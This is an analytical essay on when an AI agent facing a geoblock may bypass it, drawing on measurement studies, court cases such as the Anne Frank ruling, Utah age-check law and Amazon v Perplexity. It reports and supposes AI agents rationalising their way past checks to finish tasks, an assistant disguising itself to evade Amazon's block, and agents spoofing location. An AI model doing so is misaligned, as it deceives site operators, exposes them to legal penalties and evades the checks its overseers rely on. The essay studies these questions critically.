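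People who are blocked are often unsure of the reason too. Ablove and colleagues surveyed ten Cuban internet users, most of them technically skilled. One listed a news site as blocked by its operator when Cuba was censoring it. A Havana artist told Time magazine that sometimes "one doesn't even know where these [blocks] are coming from".

Some operators mislead visitors on purpose. For *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions*, Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues (2018) read forums where site owners discussed blocking. One owner sent visitors from chosen countries to a false notice that the site was down, and another sent them to a fake 404 page. An agent that met either page might not realise there was a location check.

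The same study found several motives besides law and licensing. Website owners complained of stolen credit cards and hacking attempts. The department store Macy's told a user that its site was visible only in places it delivered to. Serving visitors can also cost more in some regions. One content delivery network charged more than twice as much for traffic in South Africa as in North America. The legal-requirement test would treat blocks made for any of these reasons as commercial, if the agent could identify the reason.

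### Status 451 and why its absence proves little

*An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) defines the web status code 451 for cases where a server denies access "as a consequence of legal demands". Terence Eden had suggested such a code four years earlier. In *I'm in an RFC!* (Eden, 2016), he imagined eBay sending 451 to a German user who tried to view Nazi memorabilia, an example close to the Yahoo case.

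If every operator used HTTP status code 451 for regulatory geofences and nothing else, an agent could apply the legal-requirement test from the code alone. Few operators used it, however. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) tested 8,003 popular sites from 177 countries and saw the code only twice in all their experiments.

Niaki, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *ICLab*, used a larger system to test over 45,000 web addresses from 62 countries, and received status code 451 from 23 sites. Six of these appeared to be WordPress blogs that the company had blocked at the request of Turkey or Russia, as it explained on the page. Two pornography sites sent 451 to visitors in Russia with no explanation. Six more addresses used the generic 403 with a notice that access was prohibited from the visitor's location. Three of those were gambling sites that said they were complying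 with local rules but still did not use 451, the code made for legal blocks.

Afroz, Javed and colleagues tested 7,081 sites from London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Seventy-four sites that had worked in all three cities no longer did. Forty of them returned a 403 with a notice that mentioned the GDPR, and seven returned a 451. The other 27 gave no explicit notice, including a gaming site that returned an empty page with a 404.

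| Study | Test | Location blocks found | Sites that sent 451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | 8,003 sites from 177 countries, 2018 | 100 sites | The code appeared twice |
| Afroz and colleagues | 7,081 sites from three European cities, 2018 | 74 newly unavailable sites | 7 |
| Niaki and colleagues | Over 45,000 addresses from 62 countries, 2017–2018 | No overall count | 23 |
| Ablove and colleagues | 10,093 sites from Cuba, 2023 | 546 sites | 9 |

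Sites' practice may have improved since 2023. But in the Cuban tests, seven years after the code became a standard, fewer than 2% of the blocking sites used it, even though American sanctions are an obvious reason to block users in Cuba.

Receiving a 451 status code is better evidence of why a page is blocked than not receiving one, but it is not conclusive. Seven American newspapers sent 451 to Europeans because of the GDPR, although that law regulates how sites handle Europeans' data and does not order the newspapers to turn them away. A proper 451 reply should also include a link identifying whoever carries out the block, not the authority behind it, according to the web guide *451 Unavailable For Legal Reasons*.

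### When the refusal is not about location

An agent may also be refused because it is software. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that delivery networks that turn on bot detection by default blocked 26 to 37% of researchers' automated visits, compared with 0 to 16% at other networks. Sites can also treat connections from VPNs and cloud data centres differently from home connections (Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby, *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, 2026). An agent running in a data centre could therefore face either problem even if its principal, at home in the same country, did not.

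For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), Zhang requested 7,293 pages twice from the same location in October 2026, first with a simple program and then with an automated browser. The simple program received a refusal (401, 403 or 429) for 21.5% of the pages. The browser received status 200 for 43.5% of those refused pages. Some of these replies may still have been refusals despite the code, but location cannot explain why the codes differed, because it was the same both times.

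About a fifth of the pages that the simple program received with status 200 lacked the main content. Most of these were empty page frames or error pages, and a few were notices such as "location not supported". Zhang put geographic blocks and bot blocks in a single category because both leave the reader without a usable page. That makes sense for measuring failed downloads, but an agent applying the legal-requirement test needs to tell the two kinds of block apart.

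Even specialists can mistake other blocks for location blocks. In an early round of tests, McDonald and colleagues' software flagged 1,068 apparent location blocks, but when the researchers checked each one by hand in a browser, 286 (27%) were false alarms. All of these came from Akamai, a content delivery network that used the same page for location blocks and suspected abuse. An agent that made the same mistake might change its apparent location to get past a check that had nothing to do with location.

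### Other evidence an agent could use

The woman in Dublin saw only "not available in your region", but her agent has other places to look.

A site's sector is the quickest clue to why it has blocked an agent, but it can mislead. If an app both streams matches and takes bets, the streaming suggests a commercial check and the betting suggests a legal one. A block on a shopping site looks commercial, but McDonald and colleagues found 10 shopping sites that were blocked by their host, Google App Engine, which refuses visitors from sanctioned countries on every site it hosts. An agent could not have learned this from the shops' own policies.

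The full list of countries a site blocks is better evidence of its reasons. Cloudflare gave McDonald and colleagues its customers' blocking rules for July 2018. Among its largest customers, 16.5% blocked North Korea and 4.9% blocked Russia. Since North Korea has few internet users and almost no foreign trade, sanctions are the likely reason. Customers on free accounts blocked Russia and China more often than North Korea, which suggests a different motive, perhaps preventing hacking. But an agent sees only one refusal from one place. It could discover the full list only if the operator published it or if the agent connected from other countries, and an agent already connecting from other countries has less reason to stop at the check.

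An agent can sometimes find the reason for a block in a site's published terms. Polymarket, for instance, gives reasons for its groups of restricted places. About 31% of the sites that blocked Cuba mentioned compliance with the embargo somewhere on their pages, but Ablove and colleagues had to read those pages from the United States. The dating site Match.com mentioned embargoed countries in its terms, which Cubans could not open. A developer could avoid this problem by collecting sites' terms in advance. Terms that don't mention sanctions would still prove little, since a site may follow sanctions without announcing it.

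A regulator's public register can show whether an operator holds a gambling or financial licence, and where. The Dublin agent could infer from it that the app's betting pages probably need a location check, but not whether the licence is relevant to the season pass. In the EU, traders that block a customer to comply with the law must give a specific reason, so a vague notice from a trader covered by that rule is some evidence that the block is commercial.

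The agent can also ask the operator, which is the most direct method and often the best, although it takes time and the operator may not answer. Macy's gave its reason when a user asked on social media, but didn't reply when she explained that she wanted to ship to an American address. The Canadian bank President's Choice Financial told another user that its block was a security measure.

### How sure should the agent be?

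Suppose the agent has looked at this evidence and is still uncertain. A simple calculation shows how confident it would need to be before passing the check. Let B be the gain from passing a commercial geoblock, L the loss from passing a regulatory geofence, and p the chance that this check is a regulatory geofence. If the agent stops, it gains and loses nothing. If it passes, it gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Passing therefore pays on average only when

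(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the agent should stop unless it is at least 98% sure that the check is commercial. If L is 10, the threshold rises to about 9%, and if L is 1,000, it falls to 0.1%.

If the agent starts with a 20% chance that the check is legally required, passing would have an average value of 0.8 − 10 = −9.2. To get that chance below 2%, the agent needs evidence at least 12.5 times as likely to appear with a commercial geoblock as with a regulatory geofence. A notice explaining that the operator holds the rights only in Canada might be that strong, but the sector would not be.

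The absence of a 451 code is far too weak to show that a block is commercial. If operators never send the code for commercial geoblocks, and send it for regulatory geofences as often as the newspapers that openly blocked over the GDPR did (7 times in 47), then seeing no 451 lowers the estimated chance that a block is regulatory from 20% to 17.5%. At the rate in the Cuban tests (9 in 546), it falls only to 19.7%.

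The agent does much better by asking the operator. If the operator would answer truthfully, the agent could pass when the check is commercial and stop when it is not, for an average value of 0.8 minus the value lost by asking. This is better than stopping at once as long as that loss is less than 0.8, or four-fifths of what the user stood to gain.

### What the sum assumes

The most important assumption, that passing a commercial geoblock wrongs nobody and B is therefore pure gain, is often false. If passing harms others by H, the gain is B − H. In the music app example, an Irish subscriber who would otherwise have paid full price saves €8 and the firm loses €8. If the agent counts both equally, B − H is zero and the agent should never pass, even when it is certain that the check is commercial. The breach of the site's terms and any risk under copyright law also count against passing.

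The result also depends heavily on what L includes. A New Jersey gambler who fakes a location is unlikely to be prosecuted, so an agent that counted only the expected penalty might set L as low as 1. The threshold would then be 50%, and the agent would bypass checks that had nearly an even chance of being legally required. Because the test is meant to make the agent respect the law, L also has to include the harm of undermining the rule, which is a matter of judgement.

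The gain and the loss may also fall on different people, since the user gets the cheaper subscription or the blocked trade while the developer may pay the fine. An agent also repeats its decisions. If it bypasses 10,000 checks that each have a 1% chance of being legally required, it will get past about 100 regulatory geofences. The total is still positive, because 9,900 gains of 1 outweigh 100 losses of 50, but a regulator who found all 100 cases in one company's logs might treat them as a policy rather than bad luck.

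### An agent with a task to finish

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of p, and the agent has a stake in that estimate. It can finish the task if it decides that the block is commercial, but has to report failure if it decides that the block is legal. People in that position tend to find the convenient answer more convincing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An AI agent trained to complete tasks could develop a similar bias without intending to break the law.

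Learning from user ratings would make an agent worse at telling commercial geoblocks from regulatory geofences. When it wrongly stops at a commercial geoblock, the user sees an unfinished task and complains. When it wrongly passes a regulatory geofence, the user is pleased that the page loaded, and any penalty falls on someone else years later. The agent would therefore see the first kind of mistake far more often than the second.

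The bias can also come from how the agent searches. Suppose that each time it considers a regulatory geofence, it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the check is commercial. If it reconsiders whenever it concludes that the check is regulatory, and goes ahead the first time it concludes otherwise, its chance of error over five independent attempts is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Each attempt could look reasonable in the agent's log. Real attempts would not be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the chance of error would still grow with every retry. The measurement studies tested websites, not agents' judgement, so they cannot show how large the effect is in practice.

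A developer can limit the problem by having a separate model, rather than the agent doing the task, classify the block. That model could use the notice, the terms and the operator's details, without knowing what the user stands to gain. The developer could also require it to cite positive evidence, such as a stated licensing reason, before calling a block commercial, so that an unexplained block counts as legally required.

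This rule would prevent many mistakes, but the legal-requirement test would then permit little. Most of the sites in the Cuban tests gave no usable reason, so an agent following the rule would stop at nearly all of them. In Dublin, it would report the refusal and offer to write to the app's operator, even if the only obstacle was that the company had never set up payment with Irish cards.

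## Where does the line between legal and commercial checks blur?

Many location checks are partly required by law and partly chosen by the business, so an agent could not always apply the legal-requirement test even if it knew exactly why a site had refused it. A private copyright can oblige a publisher to block a whole country. A law about age can lead a site to check location, and a firm may leave a state because obeying its rules would cost too much.

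### The Anne Frank manuscripts

Anne Frank's father set up the Anne Frank Fonds (the Fund) in 1963, and it holds the copyright in her writings. A separate body, the Anne Frank Stichting (the Foundation), maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam. Copyright in part of the writings lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium and several other EU countries.

In September 2021 the Foundation, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Belgian association published a free scholarly edition of the manuscripts online, in Dutch. The site checks IP addresses and blocks visitors from countries where the copyright still applies. It tells a reader in Amsterdam that copyright is the reason, whereas most sites in the Cuban tests did not explain why they blocked visitors. Visitors from elsewhere must click a box to declare that they are in one of the listed public-domain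 countries. The site warns them that a false declaration circumvents protection measures and could make them liable for infringement.

A Dutch reader with a VPN could still get in by clicking the green box, so the Fund went to court. Two Dutch courts refused interim relief because the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the site communicated the work to the public in the Netherlands, which only the copyright holder may authorise. It was concerned that hardly anyone could publish a work online until its copyright had expired in every member state if the mere possibility of using a VPN were enough, but that the Fund might be unable to enforce its Dutch rights fully if that possibility never mattered.

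On 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* on works that are in copyright in one member state and out of copyright in others. The court held that anyone who publishes such a work online, and knows or ought to know its status, "is under an obligation to adopt effective technological measures" that limit access to visitors from the countries where it is out of copyright. A publisher who doesn't do this makes the work available to every internet user and infringes the copyright.

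A measure can be effective without being perfect, but it must suit its purpose, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between copyright and freedom of expression and information. The court considered that a "state of the art" geoblock meets this standard, and that the existence of VPNs does not by itself make it ineffective. If it did, the Fund could in practice control publication in Belgium, where it no longer has any rights. The publishers could have required a subscription or a password, but Belgian readers would then have lost their free access.

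The click-through declaration did not count as effective, because it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. De Brauw's *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), a commentary by the publishers' lawyers, concludes that a declaration alone will never be enough. The SEC's 1998 guidance, by contrast, let an offshore seller rely, within reason, on what buyers said about where they lived.

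The Dutch Supreme Court still has to decide whether this geoblock is state of the art. If it is, the publishers are not communicating the work to the Dutch public, even if some Dutch readers get past the block. If it isn't, the publishers are responsible for the infringement and the VPN provider is not. The court called VPNs lawful tools and said that a provider does not itself step in to give anyone access to a work, even if it knows some customers will use its service to get that access.

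The case doesn't settle whether a student in Amsterdam breaks the law by reading the manuscripts through a VPN, because it was about publishers and nobody had sued a reader. But the court classified the geoblock as a technological measure, so the Fund could at least attempt a claim against the student under anti-circumvention law.

The ruling on VPN providers may not protect the developer of an AI agent either. A VPN provider only carries traffic, but an agent would do much more to give the student access if it read the refusal, chose a Belgian server, clicked the green box and saved the text. It would also have made the false declaration itself.

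### How far the duty to block extends

The legal-requirement test would class the Anne Frank geoblock as legally required, but the same reasoning seems to cover ordinary streaming. In the Danish thriller example, the German service has no right to show the film in France. If it let French viewers in without any check, it would probably infringe copyright in France as well as break its contract with the producer. The Anne Frank judgment concerned a free edition of a work that was out of copyright elsewhere, but the duty arises because copyright is territorial, which is equally true for a paid film.

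On this view, many streaming geoblocks are regulatory geofences. These would include the standard example of a commercial geoblock, the one used by a streaming service that holds rights only in Canada. Under the test, an agent would then be free to evade little more than regional prices and blocks that firms set up for convenience.

A supporter of the test could reply that only public duties should count. The Fund could choose to let Dutch readers in, whereas no private company can waive American sanctions. That difference is real, and it would keep streaming on the commercial side. But an agent following this version could bypass a block that the EU's highest court says a publisher must have. The supporter would also have to explain why a right that Parliament or Congress created matters less when a private owner holds it.

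### Age checks that depend on location

Since 2023, Utah has required a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is "harmful to minors", which mostly means pornography. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 73*, whose main provisions took effect in May 2026, also treats anyone physically in Utah as visiting from there, even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. It forbids these sites to help or encourage people to get around the age check, for example by explaining how to use a VPN.

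The state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and a site can owe damages if a minor gets in. The statute places these duties on the business that runs the site and sets no penalty for a visitor who uses a VPN. Its ban on VPN instructions applies only to businesses that run adult sites, so it does not stop a general-purpose AI assistant from explaining what a VPN is to someone in Salt Lake City.

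Utah does not actually order a site to check location. A site that verified the age of every visitor in the world would comply without knowing where any of them was. Location matters because most sites want to check as few people as possible. The trade body for age-check firms had set out the choices two years earlier, in the AVP Association's *Virtual Private Networks* (2024):

- Check everyone's age.
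- Check everyone except visitors whom the site can confidently place somewhere without an age-check law, much as a betting site confirms that a gambler is in a permitted state.
- Check visitors who appear to be in a state with such a law, along with everyone on a known VPN.
- Check visitors who appear to be in such a state, and block known VPNs altogether.

The association had a commercial interest in a strict reading of age-check laws. It had found no such law, in the United States or elsewhere, with an exception for children who hide their location. Utah's new rule explicitly ruled out such an exception.

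Aylo, which owns Pornhub, sued in April 2026, arguing that no company can reliably tell whether a visitor who appears to be outside Utah is really inside it. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, warned in *New Utah Age-Verification Provisions Go Into Effect* (2026) that even a site that checked visitors from Utah could break the law if one of them used a VPN.

On 24 September, Judge David Barlow temporarily blocked the rule. He agreed with Aylo that the law "essentially imposes strict liability" on sites that get a user's location wrong, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. Silverstein (2026), in *Federal Court Blocks Utah’s “Actual-Location” Age-Verification Provision*, explains that a site could have avoided liability only by checking ages far beyond Utah. The judge thought this probably violated the dormant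 Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden interstate trade.

New Jersey's casinos check physical presence, so some businesses can do it. But a casino can turn away anyone it cannot place in New Jersey. Pornhub has visitors all over the world, and would have to demand proof of location from all of them to find the few in Utah who were hiding theirs.

The injunction covers only the physical-presence rule. *Court Agrees with EFF* (Alajaji, 2026) describes it too broadly, as blocking S.B. 73. TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks* reports that Utah began enforcing the age checks on 2 November and that officials objected to claims that the ruling had paused the whole law. The ban on encouraging VPN use also remains in force. The judge has since put the lawsuit on hold because the legislature may change the law, according to *Pornhub's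 lawsuit against Utah is on hold* (Winslow, 2026).

Suppose a 40-year-old man in Salt Lake City does not want to show his ID to an adult site that checks the ages of visitors from Utah. He asks an agent to make him appear to be in a state with no age-check law. On a narrow reading, the legal-requirement test allows this, because no law requires the location check. On the wider reading that sanctions law made necessary, the agent must refuse, because evading the location check would defeat the age check the law requires. The wider reading is better here because the agent usually can't verify that its user is 40, so an agent that helped him would also help a 14-year-old boy who claimed to be 40.

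The site's legal risk is less stable. While the injunction lasts, the site probably faces no penalty merely because a visitor in Utah hid their location. If an appeal or a new statute restores the rule, the same visit could cost it $2,500. An agent that tried to take this into account would have to follow the court case, because the site would show the same message whether or not the rule was in force.

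### Wisconsin and the United Kingdom

Wisconsin nearly went further with Assembly Bill 105, whose original version would have required adult sites to refuse any visitor whose IP address belonged to a known VPN, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Wisconsin AB 105 / SB 130*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that a site would have to leave Wisconsin or block VPN users everywhere. A man in Denver using his employer's VPN would then have met a legally required block unrelated to his location.

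Legislators removed the VPN clause in February 2026. Governor Tony Evers still vetoed the bill in April, objecting to its "intrusion into the personal privacy of Wisconsin residents", as 404 Media's *Wisconsinites Can Keep Watching Porn After Governor Vetoes Age Verification Bill* reports. An override attempt failed in May, according to Ungovr's *Wisconsin* (2026).

The UK's Online Safety Act also puts the duty on services. Since July 2025, sites that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks for users in the UK. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's guidance is that sites should not encourage people to get round the checks with a VPN, but the Act did not make it an offence for a visitor to use one. The Children's Commissioner, however, has called VPNs a "loophole that needs closing", according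 to EFF (2026).

### Leaving a place to avoid its law

A firm can avoid an expensive legal duty by refusing to serve users in the place that imposes it. Aylo did this in 2023, when it blocked its free websites in Utah instead of verifying ages there. Cabrera (2026), in *Utah won’t enforce new VPN rules for Pornhub’s parent company*, reports that some of Aylo's paid sites stayed open, because customers link a form of identification when they pay. Aylo also recently opened non-explicit material to Utah users. Utah law lets adults watch pornography after an age check, so the block was Aylo's choice rather than a legal requirement.

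In late August 2026, Utah agreed not to enforce the physical-presence rule against Aylo for the time being, on condition that the company kept its geofence in Utah. The block Aylo had chosen for itself temporarily became a term of its agreement with a regulator, though someone in Utah would have seen the same refusal throughout.

Bluesky, a small social network, made a similar choice in August 2025. A Mississippi law required social networks to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bluesky blocked the whole state because it did not want to build and run a system for these checks. If an agent spoofed a Mississippi adult's location to open an account for them, Bluesky would be serving someone in the state without the required age check, which the block was meant to prevent.

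The American newspapers that blocked European readers in 2018 faced less legal risk if one got through. The GDPR can apply to a foreign firm that offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A newspaper that blocks Europeans is plainly not offering them its services, although its advertising trackers might still count as monitoring. It is unlikely to be fined over one article that a reader in Dublin opens through an American server.

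The legal-requirement test treats all three firms alike, since no statute required them to leave. Under the test, their blocks are commercial, so the agent may bypass them. That seems acceptable for the newspaper. But an agent that bypassed Bluesky's block could expose a small company to a penalty to save the user from looking for another social network.

### Blocking more than sanctions require

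Over-compliance is particularly tempting under sanctions law because a firm can owe a penalty for a mistake it did not know it was making. Suppose a firm earns $20 a year from each of its users in Iran through a service that OFAC permits, but a few of them use it in ways that OFAC forbids. If each of those few led to the $1,000 base penalty that applied to most of the Exodus violations, the firm would lose money on its users in Iran as a whole once more than about 2% of them broke the rules. OFAC would not catch every case, but the firm would also have to pay lawyers to work out which uses were allowed, so blocking the country is cheaper.

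The harm falls on people whom the law does not target. In December 2018, the workplace chat company Slack closed the accounts of some people who lived in Canada and other countries but had connected from Iran while travelling. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake. Location spoofing would not have helped a woman whose account Slack had closed because of an old trip to Tehran, since she was already in Toronto. She needed someone at Slack to look at her case.

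A hosting company's block, such as Google App Engine's, can be broader still, because it applies to all the sites the company hosts, whatever they offer. American sanctions generally exempt information such as books, films and news, so a Cuban who reads a recipe on one of these sites is probably not receiving anything the law forbids. This is one of the better cases for letting an agent through. The site may not know about the block, and letting the Cuban read the page doesn't obviously harm anyone.

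The agent would still have to work out which part of the block the law requires and which part goes beyond it. If the same Cuban then tried to buy a saucepan from a shop on the same host, the block would look identical, but the sale could be illegal. A licence can also change what the law allows, even when nothing about the users has changed. GitHub, which stores software projects, restricted developers in Iran in 2019 and restored full service in January 2021 after OFAC gave it a licence.

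### AI developers' own country lists

AI developers run location checks too. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and in 2025 neither list included China, Russia or Iran. The reasons for these omissions vary, since the United States has a broad embargo on Iran but not on China.

Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks when it extended its location restrictions in September 2025. The extension covered companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic was concerned that such companies might have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services at home, and that they could use its models to help a foreign military or build rival systems.

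Anthropic's restriction is only partly about location, because it also depends on who owns a company. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore could report its location truthfully and still be barred. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data also depends on ownership, but Anthropic adopted its restriction as its own policy.

Sometimes a service is unavailable in a country because of a regulator. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was about data, and OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after making changes.

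Under the legal-requirement test, an agent would have to split each list country by country. It would respect the block on Iran and, for those four weeks, the one on Italy. But it could treat a block on China as commercial and help a company in Shanghai open an account, even if the developer had excluded China to keep its models away from a foreign military. No statute would require that block, but its purpose, like that of the bank's refusal of foreign logins, would be to protect other people, not to serve price or convenience. People can dispute whether the policy is wise, since it also shuts out students and small businesses that threaten nobody.

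### Do the cases form a scale?

If these cases ran along a scale from fully legal to fully commercial, an agent could become steadily more willing to bypass blocks toward the commercial end. A case's place on that scale might depend on whether a law requires the block, whether the block protects someone other than the operator, and whether the operator risks a penalty when a visitor gets through.

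| Case | Does a law require the block? | Whom does it mainly protect? | Could the operator face a penalty if a visitor gets through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Frank manuscripts | Yes | The copyright owner | No, if the block is state of the art |
| Adult site that checks ages in Utah | No, the law requires an age check | Children | Probably not for hidden visitors, while the injunction lasts |
| Bluesky in Mississippi, 2025 | No | Bluesky | Possibly |
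| American newspapers in Europe | No | The newspapers | Unlikely |
| Sanctions block on a permitted service | No | The operator | No, if the service really is permitted |
| AI developer's block on China | Not a general one | The developer, and people whom misuse could harm | Unlikely |

The features do not always occur together. The Anne Frank publishers have the clearest legal duty in the table, yet they face no penalty if a determined reader gets past a good enough block. Bluesky had no duty to block anyone, but could have been penalised for a visitor who got past its block. The penalty therefore helps in judging the risk an agent's action poses to the operator, but it is a poor guide to whether the law requires the check.

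Asking who the block protects gives more sensible results in several of these cases. It distinguishes the adult site from the newspaper, and the AI developer's security policy from the sanctions block on a recipe page. But it is harder to apply, because companies rarely explain who their blocks protect, and almost any firm could claim to be protecting somebody.

A legal duty to block is the easiest criterion to state, and a strict legal-requirement test would use no other. An agent applying that test would refuse to fetch Anne Frank's manuscripts for a student in Amsterdam but would help a 14-year-old in Salt Lake City get past an adult site's location check.

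## What do AI developers tell agents to do, and what do agents do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to respect the law, and Anthropic also tells its models not to deceive outsiders. Unlike the legal-requirement test, neither instruction depends on whether a law made the site check location. Agents do not always follow their developers' rules. In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its models had explained away evidence that should have made them stop, although it found this in hacking exercises, not at location checks.

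### Rules for models and rules for customers

A developer specification sets out how a company's models should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's, and the company also uses it in training.

Usage policies apply to customers rather than agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models for illegal activity or fraud, and the December 2024 version of Google's policy also forbids interfering with other companies' services. A developer could rely on such a policy to close the account of someone who used agents to buy and resell 5,000 cheap subscriptions. But such a policy does not cover what an agent should do when it reads "not available in your region".

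*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, quotes OpenAI's rule on law as "Comply with applicable laws" and lists it among the platform rules, which rank above anything a customer or user asks for. The word "applicable" does not settle which country's law counts. OpenAI does recognise that laws vary by place, and in its *Model Spec* (2025) it promises to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including changes due to local laws.

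Anthropic gives the law less special status. It asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws and policies and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Claude has to weigh these considerations against others. Only a few prohibitions are absolute, and they cover catastrophic acts such as helping to make biological weapons.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a website give an agent orders. OpenAI's ranking puts "untrusted text" at the bottom, and this normally includes the text of web pages. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to treat instructions it finds in documents and search results as information. The main purpose is security, because a malicious page could otherwise get an agent to send it the user's passwords. As a side effect, an agent doesn't have to follow a notice barring visitors from Ireland unless ignoring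 it would break the law, deceive or harm someone, or go beyond what the user wanted.

The two companies differ most on deception. Anthropic says Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The 2025 version of OpenAI's honesty rules is mainly about misleading the user.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect agents to use some initiative before asking for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in details the user left out while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", and should use only the tools and kinds of access the user has agreed to. Anthropic suggests that on long tasks Claude look for ways to ask a question without stopping all its work, and prefer steps it can undo. If Claude cannot finish within the rules, Anthropic would rather it report this than work around a safeguard.

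OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers teenagers, false premises and being clear about capabilities and limits, but not law or access to websites.

None of the rules described here mentions location, VPNs or geoblocks, so an agent that encounters a location check has to work out what the general rules imply. Reasonable readers could disagree about what that is.

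### Applying the rules to two location checks

Suppose a man in New York asks an agent to trade on Polymarket's international site. The site refuses him because Polymarket promised the CFTC that it would block American users. The agent has a proxy in a permitted country.

Under OpenAI's rule, the agent has to decide whether the trade would be illegal. An agent that reads the rule cautiously would stop, since the trade may break the Commodity Exchange Act. One that reads it more permissively could argue that the courts have not settled this, and that the rule forbids illegal acts, not legally doubtful ones. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should stop whether or not the trade is illegal, because using the proxy would deceive Polymarket and expose the company to a penalty.

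Suppose a woman in Dublin asks an agent to open a series on a streaming service that holds the rights only in Canada. The law is less clear here, because courts have said little about viewers who evade a geoblock. A reader could reasonably interpret OpenAI's rule as either allowing or forbidding the agent to evade the block.

Anthropic's rule raises a different question, whether using a false internet address counts as deception. On one view it does, because the service uses the address to locate the viewer and the agent has caused it to get the wrong location. Others could argue that a proxy is just a network setting, and that every streaming service knows addresses are imperfect evidence of location. The first view seems more convincing when the agent switches country only after reading the refusal, since the switch then has no purpose except to mislead the service. If the agent also has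 to enter a Canadian postal address, the deception is hard to deny.

Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own initiative than for things a user asks it to do, and for harm it causes directly than for harm that someone else causes with its help. An agent that changes its apparent location unprompted is therefore harder to defend than one that explains, when asked, what a VPN does. But sanctions law distinguishes less sharply between advice and action, as the case involving Exodus's support staff shows.

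### What site operators want from agents

Polymarket requires firms that build on Perps to check the location of the person behind an automated trade. Other site operators want to know whether a visitor is an agent at all.

Amazon is the most insistent about how agents behave in its store. Its conditions of use include terms for agents, and in a letter to the AI search company Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said it required all AI agents to act transparently there. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things when the user asks.

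According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", the label by which a browser or program identifies itself to a site. Amazon could have used that label to recognise and block the assistant. In its letter, Amazon claimed that Comet had passed itself off as Google Chrome. It also claimed that after it blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got round the block.

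Perplexity disagreed, saying that login details stayed on users' own devices and that "Easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements. Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents, so it had a commercial reason to keep a rival's out.

No law required Amazon to block Comet, so the block resembles a commercial geoblock, except that it depends on the type of visitor rather than the visitor's location. If the legal-requirement test applied to all access restrictions, it would have let the assistant disguise itself.

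### The court rulings

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Perplexity had likely acted without authorisation because Amazon had not agreed, even if the account holders had.

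The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. It reasoned that the statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that it was the users, not Perplexity, who had accessed Amazon, through their own computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

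Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, arguing that Perplexity's tool was "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). In the latest ruling in the case, on 10 September, the court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

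The August ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

The ruling is less helpful to users when it comes to location checks. If the user is considered the one accessing a site, the user may also be responsible for a false location. That could include the woman in Dublin, who might never have noticed that her agent had changed country.

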